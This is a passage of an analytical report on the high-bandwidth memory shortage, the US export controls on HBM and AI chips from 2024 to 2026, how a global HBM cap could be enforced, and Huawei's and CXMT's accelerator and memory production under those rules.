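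Cloud companies could keep buying because they were willing to spend a large share of their budgets on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expects total spending to grow by half. Those figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That seems unlikely during a building boom, so the 68% may be too high. If it is even roughly right, memory prices will restrain AI companies in 2027 even without regulation.

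### How much of this was due to HBM?

AI Frontiers attributes the first price surge, at the end of 2025, largely to memory makers shifting production from standard DRAM to HBM. That is plausible, since HBM takes three times as many wafers as standard DRAM for the same amount of memory. It explains 2026 less well, because by then AI companies were also buying ordinary memory in huge quantities. DRAMeXchange reports that cloud companies turned from AI servers to general-purpose ones as their work moved from training models to running them. AI agents need ordinary processors to run programs and tools, and those processors need DDR5. Evertiq reports that extra orders for server modules were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

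HBM contract prices fell in 2026. In the quarter that ended in May, Micron earned a gross margin of 87% in its phone and PC unit, against 83% in its cloud unit, which sells HBM along with other memory. Micron had agreed its 2026 HBM prices and volumes by December 2025, before most of the surge, so neither the fall in prices nor the lower cloud margin shows that HBM demand was weak. Once Micron could renegotiate, it secured much higher HBM prices for 2027, according to Wallstreetcn.

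A cap on HBM in 2026 would have eased the shortage without ending it, because AI companies would still have wanted server memory modules and could have outbid laptop makers for them.

### What a cap could give back

How much limiting HBM would increase the supply of conventional memory depends on how many wafers HBM takes. If it took a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers, halving HBM production would free a tenth of them, and the supply of conventional memory would rise by 12.5%. Micron expected the industry's total DRAM shipments to grow by somewhat over 20% in 2026, so the increase would equal about half a year's growth at that rate. In a market this tight, it could lower prices substantially.

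Laptop and phone makers might gain more than that at first, because AI servers contain a lot of conventional memory as well as HBM, and building fewer accelerators would free both. Nvidia's Grace Hopper, for example, pairs a GPU carrying 96 gigabytes of HBM3 with a processor that has 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones. At three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, the HBM uses as much capacity as 288 gigabytes of conventional memory, which is less than the LPDDR5X uses. Not building one of these units would free capacity for 768 gigabytes of conventional memory.

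The gain would probably shrink later as accelerator designers bought GDDR or LPDDR instead of HBM. A wafer of either would hold about three times as much data as a wafer of HBM, though with much less bandwidth. A regulator would have to watch AI companies' purchases of conventional memory as well as HBM, or accept that those companies would get some of the gain back.

A cap that froze HBM production at its current level would return no wafers to other buyers, but it would leave them more of the new capacity. If regulators measured the cap in gigabytes, HBM could still take more wafers over time. When the ratio goes from three to four, the same number of gigabytes needs a third more wafers. Capping wafers instead would avoid that, but it would also give makers a reason to get more HBM out of each wafer.

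Returning the lines to conventional memory should be technically simple, since the maker would print DDR5 designs again and leave the via and stacking tools idle. But EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* describes makers moving capacity the other way, towards HBM and servers, and there is no comparable record of a large shift back. Switching back would also take some time, and dies already printed for HBM would be no use in a laptop. Su reports that when makers tried to supply more small server modules in 2026, they ran short of components and of packaging and testing capacity, and could not change their wafer production quickly enough to match demand.

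### Would memory makers cut investment instead?

Instead of filling the freed lines with DDR5, memory makers could leave them idle, build fewer factories and profit from the high prices. This is a real worry because three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, took 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Past crashes also give them a reason to hold back. Fortune (2026) describes the industry's usual cycle, in which high prices lead makers to overinvest, prices crash and the makers pull back. In December 2025 Micron told analysts that it would keep its supply growing in step with demand, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call.

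Some evidence suggests that makers are already holding back supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that they were restricting shipments in October, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026. Han's sources may be describing what is left for buyers without long-term contracts, since a fall of that size across the whole market would be hard to reconcile with the makers' own plans.

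For existing factories, the objection is fairly weak. At an 87% gross margin, a maker spends 13 cents to produce a dollar's worth of memory. If the price halved, its margin would still be 74%, while an idle line would earn nothing. The three companies together could still gain by withholding supply, because their combined revenue from conventional memory would fall if 12.5% more of it pushed the price down by more than 11%. But each would do better by selling more while the other two held back, and smaller rivals are ready to take their customers. The Chinese maker CXMT doubled its revenue in a single quarter in 2026 and reached 9.5% of the market.

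Contracts also limit how far makers can cut. By September 2026 Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements that commit customers to buying set volumes. Many of them include a minimum price, which Micron said in June would keep its margins well above the peaks of earlier cycles. These minimums protect Micron from the kind of crash that made companies stop building in the past.

A cap announced now would come too late to change much of the supply before 2028, but it could persuade Micron to delay its later factories. Its first new Idaho factory should produce wafers in mid-2027 and the second in late 2028, while the New York site will not add supply until 2030 or later. Micron first planned $18 billion of capital spending for fiscal 2026, then raised that to about $20 billion in December 2025 and about $27 billion by June 2026. It has since announced $25 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027.

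How much a cap on HBM would reduce factory building depends on how much makers rely on HBM to justify new factories. In December 2025 Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure exceeded the whole DRAM market of 2024, but the industry took in almost twice that amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At current prices, conventional memory could justify most of the planned factories by itself. If prices collapsed, makers would cut back with or without a cap.

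Losing some investment in memory would not harm general computing. Micron, for example, is building a plant in Singapore to package HBM, and laptop buyers would lose nothing if it never opened. Governments worried about the remaining investment could let companies sell HBM only if they also made a minimum amount of conventional memory.

### Where to enforce a limit

By the same wafer arithmetic, limiting DRAM factories is a bad way to spare general computing. If HBM used a fifth of all wafers and kept its full allocation, cutting total wafer output by a tenth would reduce conventional memory supply by 12.5%, as much as halving HBM production would add. Phone and PC makers would then have to compete with cloud companies for the remaining supply, and they have fared badly in that competition in 2026.

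Leaving DRAM factories alone is risky because any of them could make HBM dies. If a cap left HBM with a tenth of the world's DRAM wafers, makers could exceed the quota by 9% by secretly diverting just 1% of their conventional wafers. An inspector who only counted wafers entering the plant would see nothing unusual. Examining the printing masks or the via tools might reveal the diversion, but that requires deep access to highly secretive factories.

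Stacking is a better stage to check. Accelerators can't use loose HBM dies until they are joined into a stack, so a maker with a hidden stockpile of dies would still have to bring them to a stacking line. Finished stacks are even easier to identify and count, and regulators can compare the number shipped with the number that arrive at packaging plants. The 2024 US export rule restricts the stacks and some of the tools for making them.

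## The US export rule on HBM of December 2024

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to restrict HBM itself. It already restricted finished AI chips and many chipmaking tools, but a Chinese designer could still buy HBM from Korea and package it with a Chinese processor. The bureau wanted to stop that without disrupting trade in ordinary memory, so its rule is a good test of how well a legal text can separate an AI input from similar goods.

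The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added an entry for HBM above a certain density to the US list of controlled goods. A company needs a licence to send this HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The bureau presumes that it will refuse the licence, but presumes that it will approve it if the receiving company has its headquarters outside these countries, as a Korean firm with a plant in China would. Sales to other countries generally need no licence unless the exporter knows that the HBM is for a Chinese company.

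Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have achieved little. The law firm Covington (2024) explains that the rule also covers foreign-made HBM through a "foreign direct product" provision, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or tools.

The rule took effect on December 2, but companies had until December 31 to comply with most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Chinese buyers had already been stocking up for months. The bureau expected the HBM controls and the rule's other changes to add only 75 licence applications a year. That number may be low partly because few companies apply when they expect a refusal.

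### Why the limit is on density

The rule covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

*memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area*

A limit on bandwidth alone would have been hard to set. Each first-generation HBM stack on AMD's Fiji cards delivered 128 gigabytes per second, and a fast GDDR7 chip for a gaming card now delivers the same. The bureau also worried that chip designers would get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks, at little extra cost. If the limit were 500 gigabytes per second, a memory maker could replace one HBM3 stack with two half-sized stacks that each deliver about 410. The smaller stacks would have the same bandwidth density as the original, so a density limit would still cover them.

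Density also matters because an accelerator has little room for memory next to the processor. Matching the H100's bandwidth takes about 450 square millimetres of HBM3 at full speed. With memory just below the legal limit, it would take almost 1,700 square millimetres, about twice the area of the H100's processor.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
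| GDDR7 chip | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |
| First-generation HBM stack | 128 | 40 | 3.2 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 |

*Densities calculated from published speeds and approximate package dimensions. The GDDR7 chip runs at 32 gigabits per second per wire and the HBM2 stack at 2.*

The bureau wrote that the threshold would "narrowly target" HBM and that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The table supports this. An HBM3 stack has nearly ten times the density of a GDDR7 chip, which would have to run 2.6 times as fast in the same package to reach the limit. Even at 48 gigabits per second per wire, about the most the GDDR7 standard allows for, the chip's density would be only 1.1. The HBM2 stack is closer to the limit, exceeding it by only about 40%.

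The rule applies to any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry standard for HBM. It doesn't mention through-silicon vias or the number of wires, so a memory maker can't avoid it by changing the construction or the name. But this breadth could cause problems for phones.

Phone memory is well below the limit today. A package with 64 wires and 77 gigabytes per second would have to be smaller than 39 square millimetres to reach it, and real packages are several times that size. The stacked phone memory that Samsung and SK Hynix are developing could come much closer. With 256 wires at the same speed per wire, it would deliver 307 gigabytes per second and exceed the limit in any package smaller than about 154 square millimetres, which is slightly smaller than a GDDR7 chip. Companies assemble most of the world's phones in China, so a phone maker could need an American licence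 to use this memory.

The bureau could solve this by raising the threshold. A limit of 5 would still cover HBM3 and its successors, but not HBM2 or its faster version, HBM2E, which reaches about 4.2. Those older stacks are still useful for AI, and Nvidia's A100 used them. As phone memory got faster, regulators enforcing a worldwide cap with a fixed density limit would face the same choice.

The threshold separates HBM from other memory, regardless of what the HBM is used for. The bureau cited supercomputing as well as AI as a reason for the rule, because it was worried about weapons design. A Chinese laboratory that wanted HBM for a climate model would need a licence just as an AI company would.

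### What the rule exempts

The HBM entry applies only when the memory is a separate product. It excludes chips that combine HBM with logic if their main function is processing. Those chips fall under the limits on finished processors instead. Without this exclusion, a processor that had little to do with AI could need a licence because it contained HBM.

HBM permanently attached to a logic die still counts as HBM if the die only controls the memory and connects it to other chips. Otherwise, a seller might have argued that any HBM4 stack was a combined chip because its base die is made with a logic process.

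The exclusion for combined chips was meant to spare other products, but buyers have used it to divert memory. A worldwide cap could avoid this problem by counting every stack when it leaves the memory maker, whatever chip it is for. This is harder under an export rule, because the rule applies to whatever product crosses the border.

The bureau issued a temporary general licence for consumer electronics. It lets companies from outside the embargoed countries keep using their Chinese plants to assemble, test and distribute products containing HBM. They can sell a finished product anywhere, including in China, as long as it is not a restricted AI product and no other control applies. The bureau explained that some consumer devices might contain HBM without being a concern for advanced AI. Hardly any do at present, so the licence weakens the control very little and mostly covers possible future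 products.

A more elaborate exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3. Based on the dimensions in the table, HBM2 at 2 gigabits per second per wire qualifies, but HBM2 at 2.4 has a density of about 3.3 and probably narrowly fails to qualify. HBM2E and HBM3 are well above the limit. A Chinese company designing a network chip, for example, could use the exception to get older memory if the finished chip stayed below the limits for AI processors.

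To qualify for the exception, the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a partner country such as South Korea. The chip's designer must buy the HBM directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the plant that will package it. The exception excludes sales to distributors and packaging in any Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, where the memory could easily be switched to another product.

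If a company from the United States or a partner country owns the packaging plant, it only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent the chips to the right designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter can forward them to the buyer only after counting the HBM units inside and comparing the total with the number it supplied.

If the two counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must find out why before it delivers those chips or sends more HBM to the same designer or plant. If it can't explain the difference, it must report the discrepancy to the bureau within 60 days of finding it. For example, an exporter that supplies 100,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 98,500 has to investigate, because the missing 1,500 stacks are 1.5% of the total. It would not have to investigate if only 800 were missing.

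This is close to the accounting that a worldwide cap would need, but the 1% figure could be awkward. Packaging fails fairly often. If 4% of packages failed and the plant returned only the working ones, every normal batch would trigger an investigation, so the plant would also have to return its failures or document their destruction. For a large industry, however, 1% may be too generous. One percent of ten million stacks is 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each.

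The bureau expected only ten reports a year under the exception, so it was probably planning for a small trade in old memory.

### Controls on stacking tools

The rule also restricts two kinds of etching machine that memory makers use to stack dies, because a ban on HBM imports would matter much less if China could make its own.

The first makes the holes for the through-silicon vias. The rule covers machines that etch silicon faster than 7 microns a minute, keep hole depth within 2% across the wafer, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At 7 microns a minute, a hole 5 microns wide and 50 deep takes about seven minutes. Speed and evenness matter because a memory maker has to produce huge numbers of vias at a reasonable cost. A machine that fell short on either could still be good enough for a laboratory.

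The second kind works on the back of the wafer. After the maker grinds the wafer thin, the machine removes a precise layer of silicon to expose the ends of the vias so they can connect to the next die. It must detect when it has reached the vias and correct for any unevenness left by the grinding.

The bureau believed that the ten-to-one ratio described the vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes, which gives makers of ordinary chips some protection. But silicon interposers also need deep vias, so the restriction makes it harder for China to build its own version of CoWoS. The rule also controls software for designing multi-chip packages if the software can handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate electrical interference. Designers of PC and server processors use such packages too, so the tool controls are less specific to HBM than the density limit on the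 stacks.

The United States restricts supplies to Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, and the December rule also changed which DRAM counts as advanced. The previous definition covered DRAM with circuits spaced 18 nanometres apart or less. The bureau found that this left out HBM, and that factories could greatly increase memory density without meeting the definition by stacking dies or making cells more compact. Under the new rule, DRAM counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square microns or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Density was calculated over the footprint of the whole stack or package, so every added layer raised it. A 16-gigabyte HBM3 stack holds 128 gigabits on about 110 square millimetres, or roughly 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, which is about four times the threshold.

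Taken literally, the capacity test would also have covered much phone memory, because phone packages often contain several stacked dies. A 12-gigabyte package holds 96 gigabits and would exceed 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre unless it was larger than 333 square millimetres. The bureau wrote that it only wanted to prevent future workarounds, especially HBM production, and did not mean to change the current effect of its controls. Bandwidth per square millimetre distinguishes HBM from phone memory far better than capacity per square millimetre, which is hardly different between the two.

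### Limits on a whole chip's memory bandwidth

The December rule still let China buy a large amount of HBM inside finished American chips. At that time, the limits on AI processors depended on how fast a chip did arithmetic, not on its memory bandwidth. The United States measures this speed as total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H100 scores about 15,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips that fit a lot of arithmetic into a small area of silicon.

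Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20. The chip has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed at 16 bits but more memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). On the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the H20 could produce about 67 tokens a second for one user, against the H100's 56. It would be far slower at training or at reading long prompts. The arithmetic limits had stopped China from buying the H100 but still allowed it to buy a chip that was slightly better at producing answers.

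In April 2025 the US government extended the limits to memory. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and supplies it had already agreed to buy, according to its quarterly results (2025).

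Including the links between chips made sense. If the links are fast enough, a buyer can get the same total memory bandwidth from a larger number of slower chips, so a limit on each chip's bandwidth has the same weakness the bureau had tried to avoid with stacks. But a limit on "a combination" of two speeds is hard for a chip designer to work with unless it comes with a formula.

The government soon loosened the policy and in July began to grant H20 licences for some Chinese customers. In August it announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds from these sales. By the end of August it had not published a regulation to carry out the plan, and Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China for the quarter, according to Fortune (2025).

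In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China more powerful chips, the H200 and the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. The bureau now judges applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just inside both limits, with a performance of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800, a fifth more than the H20.

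Total DRAM bandwidth counts all the memory a chip uses, whether HBM in the same package or GDDR on the circuit board. Memory the chip reaches over a more distant link also counts, unless the interconnect figure already includes that link. A designer therefore can't avoid the limit by replacing HBM with many GDDR7 chips, because 51 of them, at 128 gigabytes per second each, would exceed it. The density rule doesn't prevent this substitution, because GDDR7 never comes near its threshold.

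Limiting a chip's total memory bandwidth need not harm consumers if the limit is high enough. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, has about 1,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, little more than a quarter of the 2026 limit. A regulator could therefore restrict accelerators with any kind of memory and still leave gaming cards well below the limit. The gap would be much narrower if the limit were low enough to cover weaker AI chips.

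The January rule also limits quantities. For each chip model, the exporter has to show that the total processing performance shipped to China is no more than half of what US customers have received. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. At six stacks per chip, those would contain three million stacks of HBM. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment and measure their memory bandwidth, among other things.

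When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced the rule, it quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This aim helps explain why a Chinese cloud company can apply to buy an H200 containing six stacks of advanced HBM, while the bureau would presume refusal if a Chinese chip designer applied to buy the same six stacks. The policy protects the American lead in making accelerators more than it limits the amount of fast memory in China. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would have to count HBM stacks whether they were sold separately or inside accelerators.

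### The rules in late 2026

The United States has also used HBM as a sign that a chip may be for AI. Under a rule for chip factories, a manufacturer must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips until it has evidence that they are not. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, this evidence can be a statement from the company packaging the chip outside China that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for chips without HBM, starting at 35 billion. A phone processor such as Apple's A17 Pro has about 19 billion, which is below both limits.

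A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for advanced computing products going to a wider group of countries, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have a qualifying American parent company.

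The November rule was mainly meant to control remote access. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that it would bring much more scrutiny to chip sales to foreign data centres. A data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as a way to stop customers from evading the limits on physical shipments. Remote access weakens export controls on HBM in the same way, because a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Malaysia uses their HBM without importing any.

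Under the original rule, the temporary licence that covers consumer electronics expires on December 31, 2026. Without an extension, foreign companies that handle HBM in their Chinese plants would have to rely on the exception for older memory or apply for individual licences. The bureau would presume approval of their applications, so they would probably face paperwork and delay rather than lose the trade.

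## China's AI chip production under the HBM rule

Since the end of 2024, Chinese chip designers have had no legal way to buy most foreign HBM. Their output since then is the best evidence so far on whether a shortage of HBM limits how many accelerators a country can make. Most of the available figures are for Huawei, which Epoch AI credits with about 80% of China's AI chip output by computing power. Memory probably became the main limit on Huawei's production, but not until 2026, because Chinese companies had bought so much HBM before the deadline.

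### The stockpile

Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the date full compliance was required. It had stock to sell because it had failed to get its HBM into most Western accelerators. Chinese buyers also had nine months of signals from the US government before the announcement, according to AI Frontiers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, written in the last month before full compliance was required, predicted a "furious rush" to buy.

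Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which has eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives about 1.6 million chips, as both Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers report. That figure holds only if every stack went into a 910C and no packaging failed.

Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked. That leaves 8.3 million stacks in working chips. Huawei used about 6.1 million of them in late 2024 and 2025 to make 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs, which have half as much memory. The remaining 2.2 million would have been enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

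### Chinese HBM

In February 2026, AI Frontiers forecast that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield:

*7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 = 612,500*

This works only if the 7 million are stacks rather than dies. Each stack contains at least eight memory dies, so 7 million dies would make at most 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

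Making seven million stacks would have been a remarkable achievement for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. The company sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025 and planned large-scale production for 2026, according to DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In June 2026 it was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip to the faster HBM3E, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*.

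CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by the end of August, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit were testing it, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. But only 20 to 30% of it was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays these figures from Reuters, whose sources expected limited production to start by the end of the year. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

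Low yields greatly reduce CXMT's HBM output. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its HBM3 dies work and that 70% of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. At the end of 2025, CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. If each wafer held 550 dies, a year at that rate would produce about a million working eight-layer stacks. SK Hynix, with a 70% yield, would get almost three million from the same wafers.

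Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is similar. It expects Huawei to make 240,000 accelerators with four Chinese-made HBM stacks each, or just under a million stacks. Packaging failures and other Chinese buyers would add to this total, but it would still be far below 7 million.

Huawei says it has its own HBM but has not said who makes it. Epoch AI assumes that it comes from CXMT and XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice as many data pins per unit area as the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. More pins would raise the bandwidth, but Huawei's supplier would still have to stack the dies successfully.

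Huawei appears not to have enough high-bandwidth memory. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

CXMT is also working on customised DRAM, including designs that stack memory and logic, which might avoid some of the tools it needs for standard HBM. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have made samples, but it is unclear whether the designs can match HBM for running AI models or what the yields would be. The US rule does not limit what a Chinese factory sells to Huawei, whatever the memory's density. A worldwide cap would have to count this memory too, or Chinese designers could use it to get around the cap.

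### How many accelerators Huawei made

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would make 805,000 in 2025. They reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI also puts the 2025 total at about 800,000.

Forecasts for 2026 differed more. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, and that CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

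| Ascend model, 2026 | Source of memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Not HBM, probably Chinese LPDDR | 1.6 | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 3.2 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 4.0 | 80,000 |

*Epoch AI's median estimates.*

Half of these chips have no HBM. The other 750,000 are slightly fewer than the number Huawei made in 2025, when its Ascends relied on HBM. Patel and colleagues were therefore roughly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about total chip production, because Huawei found another kind of memory and still had some of its stockpile. The 950PRs would provide about 43% of the arithmetic in the 2026 chips but only 31% of the memory bandwidth.

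Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output matches the arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's matches that of 23 million. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's on the median estimate, and only 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

The amount of smuggled HBM is the least certain part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Epoch AI looked for unusual increases in revenue at two Samsung distributors, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. If the distributors charged more, the same revenue would correspond to less memory.

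Smugglers have used the rule's exemption for chips that combine HBM with a processor. According to Stan, a chip design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre and has packaging companies attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors, and couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them to remove the memory. Many memory stacks crack or warp on the way. In 2025 Patel and colleagues believed they had stopped one such scheme by exposing it, but the method evidently continued.

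A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the whole accelerator. HBM contract prices elsewhere fell in 2026, so much of the increase probably reflects scarcity in China. But these prices come from one anonymous broker, and the report gives no shipment volumes or seizures. The chip companies' own prices are better evidence. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised accelerator prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose.

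### Memory or logic?

Huawei's output could also have been low because China couldn't make enough processors. US controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so SMIC makes Huawei's processors with older equipment and gets poor yields from large dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls and was using them up.

Patel and colleagues try to separate the two limits by estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei could have made with as much HBM as it wanted. They estimate 1,175,000 for 2025, compared with the 805,000 they expected Huawei to make. For 2026 they estimate more than 5 million, compared with 300,000 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make the processors, a third of the advanced capacity they expected it to have in 2026.

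The 2025 comparison is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account of the stockpile. The gap between possible and expected production is 370,000 chips, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei began 2026 with enough foreign HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs. If so, Huawei had enough memory to close the gap in 2025. Huawei may have been saving the memory for later, or something else, such as packaging, may have limited production.

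The 2026 comparison probably overstates the rule's effect. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks, three times the stockpile. At $15 a gigabyte, these would cost $9.6 billion, more than a quarter of the world HBM market in 2025. Without the rule, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia and Google for that memory in a market that was already sold out, though it could surely have bought more than it smuggled.

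Epoch AI compares the total computing power of the AI chips Nvidia and Huawei produce, counting only the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei's weaker processors would matter almost as much as its lack of memory.

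Epoch AI assumes that memory limits chip production through 2028, so these calculations do not prove that it does. If logic or packaging ran short first, Huawei would make even fewer chips. Epoch AI also takes its estimates of wafer production from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and Wang work, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

Other analysts name several constraints. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* calls HBM the key bottleneck, while Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* lists both HBM and factory capacity. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* adds CoWoS packaging. These accounts are compatible if poor lithography mainly weakens each chip while scarce HBM limits the number of chips.

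China's behaviour suggests that HBM was the more urgent problem. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. The officials may have asked only for what they thought they could get. But in October 2026 Popa's sources still said that Chinese designers could not raise output because they were short of advanced memory.

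### Did the rule buy time?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to Huawei that year would raise its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

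The HBM rule took time to affect China's AI chip production. When it came out, Wang predicted in *Export Controls and HBM* that Chinese companies would feel it in late 2025 or 2026, after using up the memory they had bought in advance, which was about right. If Epoch AI is also right that weak processors will start to replace memory as Huawei's main constraint by 2028, memory will have been the main constraint for two or three years.

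Critics argue that the United States wasted its best opportunity by giving so much notice, and then helped create a Chinese competitor. Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that US technology controls had so far sped up China's efforts to build its own chip supply chain. HBM seemed likely to follow the same pattern. Wang attributed China's weakness in HBM more to underinvestment than to export controls, because CXMT had seen little demand for it. By keeping Samsung out, the rule gave CXMT customers who had nowhere else to buy HBM.

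In late 2024 CXMT had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, and Wang expected it to need six to eight years to catch up with the best HBM then available. Less than two years later it was already sending out samples of HBM3E, though it was still far from producing HBM3E well.

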